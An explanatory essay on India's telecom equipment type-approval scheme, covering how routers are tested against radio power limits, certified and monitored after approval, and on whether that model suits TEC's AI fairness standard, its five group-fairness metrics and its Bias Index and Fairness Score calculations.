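# Telecom type approval as a model for certifying the fairness of AI systems

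## What type approval is, and the argument for extending it to AI

Type approval is permission to sell products of a given design, which an authority grants once samples have passed prescribed tests. Governments commonly require it for equipment that connects to telephone networks or transmits by radio, such as Wi-Fi routers. A router's maker sends a sample to a laboratory, which measures it against published limits. If the sample passes, the result covers every other router of the same design, so the unit a customer buys has usually not been tested itself.

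In India, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the government's Department of Telecommunications, approves telecom equipment in this way. TEC has also written a national standard for assessing and rating the fairness of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of the people behind it want independent bodies to issue fairness certificates. It is an open question whether telecom-style approval suits a product whose behaviour depends on data, retraining and where it is used.

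### The vocabulary of approval, with a router as the example

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a common vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that a thing meets stated requirements. Its examples of such things include products, processes, people, organisations, systems, data and claims, so an AI system fits the definition.

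The same vocabulary defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". TEC states its expectations for routers in documents called Essential Requirements. *Essential Requirements for Equipment Operating in 2.4 GHz...* (2026), by the compliance firm Eleos Compliance, summarizes the version TEC published in April 2026. According to this summary, Wi-Fi in the 6 GHz band must stay between 5925 and 6425 MHz. The router must also meet limits on radiated power and electrical interference, and withstand voltage dips, static discharge and surges. Many test methods come from European and American standards, but where the radio limits differ, the Indian ones apply.

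A test determines one or more characteristics of a product by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory measures a router's output power in the prescribed way and records the result. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that approval also requires someone to decide from the evidence whether the product meets the requirements, and then to issue a statement saying so. When an independent body issues the statement, it is called a certificate. In India, laboratories test the product and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) certifies it. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission leaves the certification of radio transmitters to private bodies that it has approved. These bodies must also check samples of certified products, taken from the maker or the market, a practice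 known as surveillance.

The "type" in type approval is the design that the certificate covers. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) calls this a "model", and under its *Testing & Certification Procedure* (2024) a maker needs only one certificate per model, however many units it sells. The certificate shows only that the model meets the requirements set for it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot standard that covers only the cord gives no assurance about the heating element. TEC likewise leaves makers responsible for whatever quality and reliability they claim, so its certificate is no evidence that a router is fast or will last.

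This process shifts the buyer's trust from the maker to the laboratory, so someone must vouch for the laboratory. An authoritative body does this through accreditation, a formal statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in performing named tasks. Designation is a government's decision that a laboratory's results count under its own rules. TEC designates laboratories to test telecom equipment against specified Essential Requirements. Accreditation for radio measurements is evidence that a laboratory can measure a router properly, but the laboratory also needs TEC's designation for that measurement to have legal use in India.

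The remaining distinction concerns who does the assessing:

- **First party:** the maker, or anyone whom the maker controls. ISO/IEC include an outside consultant who runs an internal audit on the maker's behalf.
- **Second party:** someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. ISO/IEC's examples include regulators that enforce consumer-protection law.
- **Third party:** someone independent of the maker and without a user's interest.

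A supplier's declaration is the maker's own signed statement that its product meets the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations are generally suitable when a faulty product would do little harm, or when penalties and recalls can deal with it. Third-party certification may give more confidence because the certifier must make its decision free of commercial pressure.

A router may currently be sold in India with laboratory evidence for its radio power and only the maker's declaration for much of its security. Besides the radio and safety tests, India has required security certification for internet routers and for Wi-Fi equipment on customers' premises since October 2024. Some makers could not have the testing done in time. The Ministry of Communications' *Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya Scindia Announces Major Strategic Reforms...* (2025) describes an interim scheme in which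 the maker declares that its equipment complies with most of the security requirements, submits the equipment to a designated laboratory at the same time, and undertakes to fix any shortfalls the laboratory finds. By the end of December 2025 the department had issued 107 interim certificates under the scheme, and it extended the scheme for two more years.

### What it means for a system to treat groups unfairly

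Employers, banks and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview or lend to. These systems learn from records of past decisions and outcomes, and can learn the prejudices in those records. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), the paper that proposed the fairness certificate, describes a system Amazon built to shortlist job applicants from their résumés. By 2015 the company had noticed that the system's ratings favoured men for technical posts such as software developer. The system had learned this preference from its training data, which consisted mostly of male employees' résumés.

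Sex is a protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic, like race or caste, across which an assessor compares outcomes. A group fairness metric expresses this comparison as a number. It may compare how often two groups receive the favourable outcome, or how often the system makes errors about each. Equal treatment gives zero if the metric is a difference and one if it is a ratio.

Agarwal and colleagues use the German Credit dataset, a public collection of records that class each person as a good or a bad credit risk. In the records they used to train a model, women were labelled "good" 8.5 percentage points less often than men, or 0.88 times as often, which implies rates of roughly 64% and 72%. They then tested the model on records held back from training and found that its mistakes favoured men, whether or not the men would have repaid a loan. It correctly classed good-risk men as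 good 6.8 points more often than good-risk women, and wrongly classed bad-risk men as good 13.3 points more often than bad-risk women.

Group metrics average over many people, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the average may misrepresent individuals. Individual fairness is a separate idea, that two people who differ only in a protected attribute should receive similar outcomes. Gaps between groups are also not always unjust. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a diagnostic system that found it equally often in both would be inaccurate.

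### TEC and its fairness standard

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) writes technical standards for Indian telecom equipment, designates laboratories and contributes to international standards work. It also administers India's compulsory approval scheme, the Mandatory Testing and Certification of Telecommunication Equipment (MTCTE), which came into force in October 2018. According to TEC, MTCTE certification is meant to ensure that equipment does not degrade the network it joins, is safe for its users, does not compromise network security, keeps its radio emissions within limits and complies with the relevant regulatory standards. None of these aims concerns how a product treats one group of people compared with another, so TEC took on a different kind of requirement when it turned to fairness.

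Avinash Agarwal, the certificate proposal's first author, worked at TEC when the paper appeared in January 2022. A month later, TEC invited suggestions on how to assess the fairness of AI systems on a voluntary basis. TEC argued in the notice, reproduced in Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems to build public trust*, that start-ups and small firms in particular would gain, because a certificate from "a neutral government agency such as TEC" would make their products more credible. The standard, TEC 57050:2023, followed on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. It sets out procedures for assessing and rating fairness. TEC has since signed agreements with Amrita University and the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi, to develop assessment tools and a certification framework.

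K. Rajaraman, then India's telecommunications secretary, unveiled the fairness standard at an event where the government also introduced an online module for the voluntary certification of telecom products. The same organisation presented both the standard and the module. According to BharatNet's *The Online Certification Approval System introduced by the Telecom Engineering Centre*, the module handles several kinds of certificate, including type approval.

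Telecom certification was further along than AI fairness certification, with laboratories, fees, forms and a label for the box. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes India's arrangements for certifying AI fairness only as "evolving". It reports proposals for leading academic institutions to set up fairness laboratories and assess systems for developers who volunteer, on the reasoning that universities are less likely to have corporate conflicts of interest. According to the paper, these plans are at an early stage and may need policy support.

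### The argument for transfer

The telecom model is appealing first because buyers usually cannot test products themselves. Most organisations that buy a hiring system cannot audit it, just as most people who buy a router lack the equipment to measure its emissions. Agarwal and colleagues note that small service providers, as well as large corporations and governments, use AI systems, and that many of these users lack the money or technical knowledge to test them. Many developers test their own products, but Agarwal and Nene observe that developers generally do not issue certificates based on these internal checks. Agarwal and Nene also regard self-certification without outside oversight as insufficient for accountability.

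Type approval would also reduce duplicated work. If a thousand firms buy the same hiring system, one good test can serve all of them, and the developer answers one set of questions instead of a thousand. Published results would let buyers compare rival products on the same scale.

Set out in full, the case for carrying telecom approval over to AI fairness rests on five premises:

1. **An authority can state the requirement as a measurable pass mark.** For a router this might be a limit on radiated power. For a loan model it would be the largest acceptable gap between groups on some chosen metric.
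2. **Any competent laboratory would get the same result.** Otherwise a pass depends partly on where the developer takes the product, and developers will learn where to go.
3. **What the laboratory tested is what people use, and it stays so, or someone catches the changes.** Under TEC's rules a router with different hardware or a different software version counts as a different model and needs its own approval, apart from certain related models that TEC certifies together.
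4. **The tester is competent and independent.** Accreditation is meant to secure the competence. The independence has to come from who the tester is and who controls it.
5. **Another country can rely on the result.** Carnahan and Phelps note that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages members to accept each other's assessments, provided that the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to its own.

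If all five hold, a buyer can rely on the certificate without having seen the test, even if the test was done in another country.

The premises serve different purposes. A laboratory needs a pass mark to certify a loan model, though without one it can still measure the model and publish the figures, which may be useful. Recognition abroad is needed only for trade, since a fairness certificate that no other country accepted could still be worth having in India. That recognition also depends on repeatable results and trustworthy testers, because a foreign authority has little reason to accept a measurement that its own laboratories could not reproduce or that came from a laboratory it does not trust.

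This argument is a reconstruction, because Agarwal and colleagues do not derive their certificate from telecom approval, although one of them worked for the body that grants it. They compare it with the security audit of websites, in which designated agencies examine a site against an accepted benchmark such as the OWASP Top 10, a published list of common security weaknesses in web applications. Both models use a public benchmark and an outside examiner, but a website audit covers one site as its owner runs it at the time, while type approval covers a design and every copy of it that the maker sells. A company that buys a hiring system off the shelf is in much the same position as someone buying a router, whereas a bank that builds a loan model for its own customers and retrains it on their repayments is more like the owner of a website. Agarwal and colleagues want certificates for both off-the-shelf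 products and systems that a developer builds for a single client.

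## How a telecom product is tested and approved

Suppose a foreign company wants to sell a home Wi-Fi router in India. TEC must certify the model under MTCTE, the compulsory scheme, before anyone imports it for sale. The company needs an Indian representative, a laboratory's test report and a 20,000-rupee fee for TEC. If the papers are in order, TEC should issue the certificate about three weeks after the report.

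### The legal basis

In September 2017 the government amended the Indian Telegraph Rules of 1951 to require testing and certification for every kind of telecom equipment that it names in a public notice. It now adds products under the Telecommunications Act 2023. In February 2025, the Department of Telecommunications (2025) used that Act to set requirements for 14 kinds of equipment, including satellite user terminals and web application firewalls. It gave the industry 180 days, after which nobody may import, sell, distribute or use those products outside the scheme.

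India Code, the official collection of Indian legislation, also lists a set of 2025 rules under the Act on telecom standards, conformity assessment and certification. According to the Department of Telecommunications' *Mandatory Testing & Certification Of Telecommunication Equipment (MTCTE)*, these rules require a "Certificate of Conformity Assessment" before anyone may sell notified equipment, put it into a network or otherwise use it in India. The department still refers applicants to TEC's older procedure of April 2024, as amended.

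The department's page lists four of the five aims in TEC's procedure, omitting network security. The scheme exempts goods made only for export, devices that travellers bring in for personal use, and samples that a company imports for testing, research or demonstration.

### From application to label

Only a firm incorporated in India can apply, so a foreign maker appoints an Indian representative, who takes on the maker's duties under the scheme. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre first checks the firm's registration, its agreement with the maker, and its shareholders and their citizenship. The applicant then enters the model on an online portal, names the factories, and uploads a data sheet and a bill of materials, which describes the product's main components. A router's bill of materials must identify each circuit board and every power, signal, control, data and communication port.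 An official checks these details before the applicant pays anything, and may send the bill of materials back for correction up to three times.

The portal then shows the applicant the fee, the Essential Requirements that apply, and which of two routes the product will take. On the general route, TEC compares the laboratory's results with the requirements and normally issues a certificate four to eight weeks after receiving complete reports. Under the 2024 procedure, this route covers only 11 kinds of equipment, nearly all of them radio systems such as cellular base stations. On the simplified route, TEC does not evaluate the test reports, although it may ask questions about them, and the certificate normally takes fifteen working days. The simplified list has 48 entries, including modems, Wi-Fi equipment, internet routers and the core of a 5G network. The Department of Telecommunications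 moved some products from the general route to the simplified one in 2022.

So nobody in government routinely checks the home router's measurements against the limits. The certificate is about as reliable as the laboratory's report, and TEC's main safeguard is its earlier decision to designate that laboratory.

TEC's fee is 10,000 rupees for simple items such as modems and cordless telephones, 20,000 for Wi-Fi equipment, 30,000 for most larger network equipment and 50,000 for a family of related models. Applicants pay the same fee to modify or renew a certificate. The laboratory charges separately, at its own rates.

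The applicant chooses a laboratory that TEC has designated for the relevant tests and pays it directly. TEC's regional offices can also do testing. A test report may be up to five years old when the applicant submits it. For electrical safety, TEC also accepts a certificate from the Bureau of Indian Standards or a report from a laboratory that the Bureau recognises. It has at times also accepted electrical safety reports from accredited laboratories abroad.

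TEC also issues a voluntary Type Approval Certificate, which uses a different set of specifications, the Generic Requirements. A maker that holds a certificate based on the current Generic Requirements needs to test only what the Essential Requirements add.

An ordinary MTCTE certificate is valid for ten years. The maker must label the product with TEC's logo, the letters MTCTE and a nine-digit certificate number. A device with a built-in screen may show the label electronically instead, as long as a user can reach it within four menu steps. TEC also publishes the details of certified equipment on its portal, so a buyer can check a label against them.

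An applicant whom TEC refuses has 30 days to appeal. A committee of at least three people, none of them directly involved in the original decision, hears the appeal. Only the maker or its representative can appeal. A customer who thinks TEC should not have certified a router can only complain, which may prompt an inspection. This gap is small for routers but would be larger for a hiring system, because a wrong certificate would harm job applicants, who are neither the maker nor the buyer.

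### What the laboratory measures

A set of Essential Requirements is mainly a list of characteristics, each paired with the standard a laboratory must test it against. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre's *Essential Requirements for IoT Gateway* (2024) covers devices that connect sensors and other equipment to a network. It begins with the product's route and fee group and then lists the characteristics. The first is "Conducted And Radiated Emission", meaning unwanted electrical energy that leaves the device along its cables or through the air.

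Emission is half of electromagnetic compatibility. According to the website Bharat Digicom, a device should not disturb other equipment and should keep working when other equipment disturbs it. To test the second property, called immunity, the laboratory subjects the router to disturbances such as static discharges and power surges and watches how it behaves.

Electrical safety tests check for hazards to the user, such as shock and overheating. Granite River Labs' *A Comprehensive Guide to TEC Certification* describes how a maker that cannot remove a hazard or guard against it must warn about the remaining risk through markings and instructions. Mobile phones and radios worn on the body must also be tested for how much radio energy the body absorbs. The Indian limit is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue.

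Radio tests cover the signal the router is meant to send and any stray signals. The standard has to fix the test arrangement as well as the limit, because two laboratories using different arrangements could get different results from the same device. Texas Instruments' *Spurious Radiations* describes how stray energy can leave a receiver through its antenna connection or its casing. A laboratory can connect a specified electrical load in place of the antenna and measure the power reaching it, then separately measure what escapes through the casing. For portable equipment without an antenna socket, it measures what the casing and antenna radiate together.

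Interface tests check that the router can exchange data properly with other equipment. According to Eleos Compliance, a laboratory tests a Wi-Fi device's Ethernet ports against the international Ethernet standards and checks that access points correctly handle IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Optical ports have other measurable properties, such as the power and wavelength of the light they send and the weakest signal they can read.

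The latest Wi-Fi requirements may still change. Eleos Compliance lists the April 2026 version as in force, but IB-Lenhardt's *India* (2026) reports that TEC issued it as a draft and took comments until early June. The legal limits on radio power in the 6 GHz band come from a separate government notice of January 2026, which took effect immediately.

### One router against the limits

That notice opened the lower part of the band to Wi-Fi without a licence. CAICT's *India*, a summary by a Chinese telecom research institute, gives two ceilings on power: 30 dBm for indoor equipment and 14 dBm for very-low-power outdoor equipment. The unit dBm expresses power on a logarithmic scale relative to one milliwatt:

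power in dBm = 10 × log₁₀(power in milliwatts)

Every increase of 10 dBm multiplies the power by ten. *wireless-regdb*, Kansal's proposed update to a database of national Wi-Fi rules, converts the limits from dBm to milliwatts, giving 1,000 indoors and 25 outdoors.

The ceilings apply to "equivalent isotropic radiated power". This is the power that an imaginary antenna radiating equally in every direction would need to match the real antenna in the direction where it radiates most strongly. If cable losses are negligible, the laboratory can calculate it by adding the transmitter's power in dBm to the antenna's gain in decibels. The power in each megahertz is also limited, and Narmadi's *India* gives that limit as 11 dBm per MHz indoors.

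A hypothetical router's transmitter delivers 22 dBm to an antenna with a gain of 5 decibels, so the router radiates 27 dBm, or about 500 milliwatts. If it spreads that power evenly over an 80 MHz channel, it radiates about 6.3 milliwatts per MHz, or 8 dBm per MHz. On a 20 MHz channel, the same power gives about 25 milliwatts per MHz, or 14 dBm per MHz.

| Check | Router | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
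| Total power, indoors | 27 dBm | 30 dBm | Pass |
| Power density, 80 MHz channel | 8 dBm per MHz | 11 dBm per MHz | Pass |
| Power density, 20 MHz channel | 14 dBm per MHz | 11 dBm per MHz | Fail |
| Total power, outdoors | 27 dBm | 14 dBm | Fail |

The router fails in one of its ordinary indoor settings even though it uses only half the permitted total power. The maker could fix this in software by cutting the radiated power to 24 dBm whenever the router uses a 20 MHz channel. A laboratory that tested only the widest channel would have missed the problem. Testers of physical products must therefore also choose which settings to examine, and a good test procedure specifies them in advance.

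The last row concerns the place of use. The same router is acceptable in a living room but radiates about twenty times the power allowed in a garden. The government therefore sets a separate limit for each category of equipment and restricts where it may be used. For example, Narmadi reports that nobody may use indoor devices in moving vehicles or any of these devices on oil platforms. A laboratory can confirm that the router meets the indoor limit, but cannot ensure that its owner keeps it indoors. Telecom approval can already handle some dependence on context because "indoors" and "outdoors" are only two cases, and the regulator knows in advance which limit applies to each.

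### Why one sample can stand for thousands

The laboratory might test one router out of a hundred thousand. The result is evidence about the others because they share a design and the measured properties depend mostly on that design. Routers with the same circuit boards, radio chips, antenna and software should radiate nearly the same power. The bill of materials records much of the design, so an inspector can later use it to check whether a router from a shop contains a different circuit board.

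The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) extends this reasoning from identical products to similar ones. Makers often build several models around one circuit board, with different numbers of ports. If the model with the most ports passes, TEC certifies up to nine models with fewer ports on the same certificate without testing them. For radios that differ in power, the laboratory tests the most powerful one, and for optical cables, the one with the most fibres.

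In each case engineers have reason to think they know which version is hardest to get through the test, so a pass for that version covers the easier ones. TEC does not apply this shortcut to everything. For a family of large routers built from interchangeable cards and frames, it accepts technical tests on the highest-capacity frame alone, with every type of card and port fitted. But it requires separate safety and electromagnetic tests for every frame, presumably because a smaller enclosure does not always run cooler or emit less interference. A radio that works in several frequency bands needs a test in each of those bands that India uses.

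A loan model has no obvious equivalent of the largest configuration. A bank might expect the version with the most input data, or the one serving the most varied customers, to be the hardest to make fair, but a pass for that version would be weak evidence about the others. Testing one version in place of the rest requires knowing how the measured property changes between versions, which can be worked out for radios from physics.

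TEC also limits certification to complete, independent devices and does not certify systems that a customer assembles from several of them. If a company connects a certified router to a certified switch, TEC does not assess the combination. This is reasonable for devices with standard connectors. But employers commonly combine a hiring system with their own forms, cut-off scores and human reviewers, so a certificate for the software alone would not cover the stage where applicants get an interview or a rejection.

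### What happens after the first sample

Units made after the test may not match the tested design. Suppliers change, workers make mistakes, and a maker might switch to a cheaper part. How much a certificate assures about later units depends on how the certifier deals with these differences.

ISO/IEC set out the choices in ISO/IEC 17067 (2013), their guide to product certification. They describe seven common kinds of scheme, which differ mainly in the checks that follow the first assessment:

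| Type | What the certifier assesses first | What it checks later |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | One or more samples of a design | Nothing |
| 1b | A particular batch | Nothing |
| 2 | Samples | Samples from the market |
| 3 | Samples | Samples from the factory, and the production process |
| 4 | Samples | Samples from the factory and the market, and the production process |
| 5 | Samples | As type 4, with audits of the maker's management system |
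| 6 | A service or process | How the provider runs it, with management audits |

Type 1a gives the weakest assurance about the router a customer buys. The certifier states only that the design met the requirements, and its statement does not cover units made afterwards. It may let the maker base a declaration that later units conform on the certificate, but the certifier does not vouch for that declaration. Type 1b gives firmer assurance about fewer products, since the certificate covers one batch and the certifier may test every unit in it.

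Each later check catches a different fault. Testing samples from the factory can reveal a bad production run before it reaches the shops. Testing samples from the market can also reveal damage or substitution on the way to the customer. However, ISO/IEC warn that buying and testing market samples can take extensive resources, and that there may be little anyone can do about faulty goods by then. An assessment of production examines the causes of variation directly. ISO/IEC describe type 5, which combines all these checks with management audits, as often used and well tried.

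No single row fits all AI systems. Software that a developer sells as a fixed version resembles a manufactured product, although copying it introduces almost none of the variation that factory checks are meant to catch. A system that the developer runs online and keeps updating is more like the services in type 6, where the certifier returns to check how the provider runs the service. ISO/IEC are also moving beyond manufactured goods, with a June 2025 draft of a second edition that extends the guide to conformity assessment schemes in general.

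### Checks on Indian goods already on sale

India's scheme falls between the types. TEC's certificate covers any number of units of the certified model, which is more than type 1a covers, yet it is usually based on a type 1a test. The applicant names its factories, but TEC does not have to visit them before certifying the product, so TEC at first assumes that manufacturing is controlled.

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has wide powers to check equipment after approval. Officials may inspect or test it at any time, in a factory, a shop or a working network. They may act on complaints, on reports from network operators or on what they see for sale online. If checking documents does not resolve a suspicion, they can take a sample from the maker or buy one at random. The maker pays for the test and gets the money back if the sample conforms.

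Officials may also inspect a factory when users report problems with a certified product, or when they have reason to think production has become inconsistent. The maker then has three months to correct any fault, or TEC withdraws the certificate. Forging the label is a crime, and anyone caught selling uncertified or non-conforming equipment must stop immediately and obtain certification within 180 days, at ten times the normal fee. If they do not, the authority may seize the equipment and have it destroyed.

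These penalties are serious, but the procedure sets no minimum number of models that TEC must check each year. A product that attracts no complaints could go the full ten years without a second test. In the United States, private certifiers must re-test a share of approved radio products whether or not anyone complains. This matters for faults that customers cannot notice. Few households would detect that their router radiates too much power, just as a rejected job applicant rarely sees how an AI system rated everyone else.

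### Missing laboratories and moving deadlines

India made testing compulsory before it had laboratories for all the tests. TEC's procedure therefore includes a provisional certificate, which lets a maker sell equipment that has not met some of the requirements because of the "non-availability of complete testing infrastructure in the country". The certificate normally lasts two years. If the laboratories are still missing after that and the unmet requirements have not changed, TEC may issue another for two more years, so equipment can be sold for four years without some of its required testing.

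TEC has also waived particular tests, one type of equipment at a time. Notices on the Department of Telecommunications portal show five such exemptions in about ten weeks of 2023, for equipment including cellular repeaters, mobile radio systems and optical fibre. In June 2023 the department also postponed the compulsory dates for the scheme's third and fourth phases, each of which brings in a group of products, and delayed security testing for Wi-Fi equipment and internet routers. A year earlier it had removed five products from the scheme. Eleos Compliance reports that makers could submit their own declaration instead of a test report for certain 5G radio characteristics until 30 June 2026.

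To get more use out of existing laboratories, TEC now allows a laboratory designated to test one product against a named standard to run the same test on other products. There were too few telecom laboratories when the deadlines came, even though they could buy equipment and train staff for established international test methods. Universities that hope to become India's fairness laboratories would probably have more difficulty, because they have no such methods to prepare for.

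TEC's own fee is a minor cost for an importer whose router sells in large numbers. It matters more to a firm that imports small quantities of many models, because every model outside a recognised family needs its own application and tests. Delay also costs money, and the fifteen-day target excludes any wait for a laboratory because it begins only once the applicant has submitted complete reports.

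The government has responded mostly by making the process easier. In July 2022 it doubled the validity of new certificates from five years to ten, and the 2024 procedure abolished the charge for evaluating test reports. Bureaucrats India's *Telecom security rules reset for 2026 with longer certifications, lower fees* describes further fee cuts and simpler device testing. According to CAICT, TEC proposed in July 2026 that Wi-Fi access points certified by the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, could skip the tests that certification already covers. The proposal concerns the Generic Requirements for access points, and therefore the voluntary certificates based on them.

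Accepting an equivalent test from elsewhere saves money and loses little evidence. Making certificates valid for longer is riskier than it looks, because TEC does not generally apply revised requirements to models it has already certified. A router certified in 2026 may still be on sale in 2035 under the 2026 limits, unless the maker changes the product or TEC decides to test it again.

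## India's fairness standard and the score it produces

In February 2022, just over three years after its compulsory telecom scheme began, TEC asked the public how to assess the fairness of AI systems. It could take many of its router test methods from European and American standards, but it had much less to draw on for fairness. India's technology industry replied that it was too early for any kind of standard.

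### From consultation to standard

The consultation opened on 22 February and lasted two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Fairness Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Communications Today's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ML systems* gave one reason for it: checking for fairness would become a legal requirement once courts and government services used AI.

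nasscom (2022), the Indian technology industry's association, objected that fairness is a value judgement with no agreed definition. Giving every group the same resources is one idea of fairness, and giving each group what it needs to succeed is another. Views also differ between cultures, and no Indian government body had adopted an official definition. nasscom concluded that the concept was not yet clear enough for even a voluntary standard.

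TEC went ahead and issued a draft on 29 December 2022. In its comments on the draft, nasscom (2023) was more favourable and agreed that the industry needed uniform metrics. It still doubted that one standard could apply to every sector, and asked TEC to test the draft with the regulators for telecom, banking and securities. It suggested trying the draft on the government's own systems, such as Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to check in air passengers. It also proposed a label based on a system's fairness score, which would have resembled the TEC label on a router.

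The Software Alliance (BSA), a lobby group for large software companies, was more critical. In *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment* (2023), it argued that TEC acknowledged that the right metric depends on context, yet still prescribed how to test and score a system. BSA wanted TEC to cover only high-risk uses and to endorse self-assessment instead of outside audits. It also pointed out that, although the draft standard was voluntary, TEC foresaw that regulators in some sectors might require certificates from third-party auditors. A banking regulator could therefore make the standard compulsory for lenders without TEC changing the text.

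TEC published the final version, TEC 57050:2023, on 7 July 2023. The details of its contents here come from papers by TEC officials and their co-authors, not from the standard itself. The fullest account is in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025).

### The three steps of an assessment

The first step is to estimate the risk of bias. Agarwal and Nene describe a self-assessment questionnaire about the system's components, its data and the kind of model it uses. The answers place the system at high, medium or low risk. The standard distinguishes three sources of bias:

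- Pre-existing bias comes from inequities that the training data reflect, as with Amazon's résumés.
- Technical bias enters through the design of the algorithm or the way developers train it.
- Emergent bias appears when a system meets a setting it was not built for.

The risk level helps determine what test data the assessor needs, how varied the data should be and how much risk is acceptable. BSA's letter quotes some of the draft's language on high risk, which covered systems that could seriously harm people's safety or significantly affect whether they qualify for certain benefits. A loan model would probably count as high risk, but a speech-to-text tool probably would not.

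The second step is to choose fairness metrics and thresholds that suit the use. This differs greatly from telecom approval, where TEC sets the limit on a router's emissions and the maker has no say. According to Agarwal and Nene, the fairness standard helps developers set benchmarks for their own tests. Two developers with similar hiring systems could therefore have different pass marks.

In the third step, bias testing, an assessor reviews how the developer built the system, calculates the chosen metrics and explores scenarios that might arise in use. The testing should cover the system before and after deployment. The assessor may examine the data, the model, the user interface and the infrastructure separately. The available methods depend on how much of the model's inner workings the developer reveals. The standard includes a template for the final report.

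### Tables of records, and the proposal to go further

The standard covers only supervised learning on tabular data. Tabular data come in rows and columns, such as one row per loan applicant. In supervised learning, a model learns from past cases with known answers, such as whether each borrower repaid. These limits suit the metrics, because an assessor needs to know each person's group and outcome to calculate a gap between groups. They also exclude systems that analyse photographs and the language models behind chatbots.

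Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending the standard to images, free text and language models. For images, they suggest recording visible attributes such as age and sex in a table, so that an assessor can count who is represented. They also recommend testing a model on a second dataset, because a model that does well on one collection of photographs and badly on another may have learned quirks of the first. Other methods show which parts of an image most influenced a prediction, and could reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant.

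One of the proposed text methods is the Word Embedding Association Test. Many language systems represent each word as a list of numbers that defines a point in space, with related words close together. The test measures whether words such as "engineer" lie closer to male terms than to female ones. Another method swaps "he" and "she" throughout a set of test texts and checks whether the model performs equally well on both versions. For language models, an assessor could also compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, or look for stereotypes in the text it generates.

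The gender-swap test would fit the existing scoring more easily than a word-association test, because it produces a difference in performance with an ideal value of zero, much like the metrics for loan models. A word-association result describes the model's internal representation of language rather than what happens to any person. A system could have skewed associations and still treat job applicants equally, or the reverse.

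### The five metrics

The standard's combined scores come from the 2022 paper in which Agarwal and colleagues proposed the fairness certificate. They use five metrics. Each compares a "privileged" group, which the assessor expects to be at an advantage, with an "unprivileged" one. Three quantities are enough to define all five:

- F is the share of a group's training records that carry the favourable label.
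- T is the true positive rate. Among people whose actual outcome was favourable, it is the share for whom the model predicted that outcome.
- W is the false positive rate. Among people whose actual outcome was unfavourable, it is the share for whom the model wrongly predicted a favourable one.

With p for the privileged group and u for the unprivileged group, the metrics are:

| Metric | Formula | Ideal value | Describes |
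|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Fᵤ − Fₚ | 0 | Training data |
| Disparate impact | Fᵤ ÷ Fₚ | 1 | Training data |
| Equal opportunity difference | Tₚ − Tᵤ | 0 | Model's predictions |
| False-positive-rate difference | Wₚ − Wᵤ | 0 | Model's predictions |
| Average odds difference | [(Tᵤ − Tₚ) + (Wᵤ − Wₚ)] ÷ 2 | 0 | Model's predictions |

Agarwal and colleagues call the fourth metric "equal mis-opportunity". They calculate the first two metrics from the labels in the training data, so these would be the same for any model trained on those data. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), a paper about a testing tool for the standard, calculates both from a model's predictions instead. It also reverses the order of the groups, so its disparate impact is the privileged group's rate divided by the unprivileged group's.

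One example uses the UCI Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 United States census. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the favourable outcome. For race, Agarwal and colleagues compare white people with everyone else. The statistical parity difference is −0.1019 and the disparate impact is 0.5990. These figures imply that about 25% of white people in the training data earned over $50,000, compared with 15% of the others.

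The difference and the ratio compare the same two percentages, but the ratio is much more sensitive to a gap between them when the favourable outcome is rare. If 2% of one group and 1% of another receive a loan, the difference is one percentage point, close to the ideal of zero, while the ratio is 0.5, far from the ideal of 1.

The remaining metrics compare error rates between groups. An equal opportunity difference of 0.0052 means the model correctly classed white high earners as such half a percentage point more often than other high earners. The false-positive-rate difference of 0.0443 means it wrongly classed white lower earners as high earners 4.4 percentage points more often than other lower earners. Both calculations need past cases with known outcomes, which can be hard to get. For example, a bank does not learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

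The average odds difference, −0.0247, is the average of those two gaps with the sign reversed, so it adds no new information. It can also hide a problem when the gaps run in opposite directions. In another of the paper's tests, the two gaps between men and women were −0.0766 and 0.0647, and the average odds difference was only 0.0060.

### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

Five metrics and three protected attributes give fifteen numbers for a single system, which is a lot for a buyer to compare. Agarwal and colleagues combine them in two stages. The Bias Index summarises the metrics for one protected attribute:

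Bias Index = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) ÷ n]

Each g is the gap between a metric and its ideal value, and n is the number of metrics. For race in the UCI Adult data, the calculation runs as follows:

| Metric | Value | Ideal | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.1019 | 0 | −0.1019 | 0.0104 |
| Disparate impact | 0.5990 | 1 | −0.4010 | 0.1608 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.0052 | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.0000 |
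| False-positive-rate difference | 0.0443 | 0 | 0.0443 | 0.0020 |
| Average odds difference | −0.0247 | 0 | −0.0247 | 0.0006 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.1738. Dividing by five gives 0.0348, and the square root of that is 0.1864, the published Bias Index.

The Fairness Score then combines the Bias Indexes, B, of all m protected attributes:

Fairness Score = 1 − √[(B₁² + B₂² + … + Bₘ²) ÷ m]

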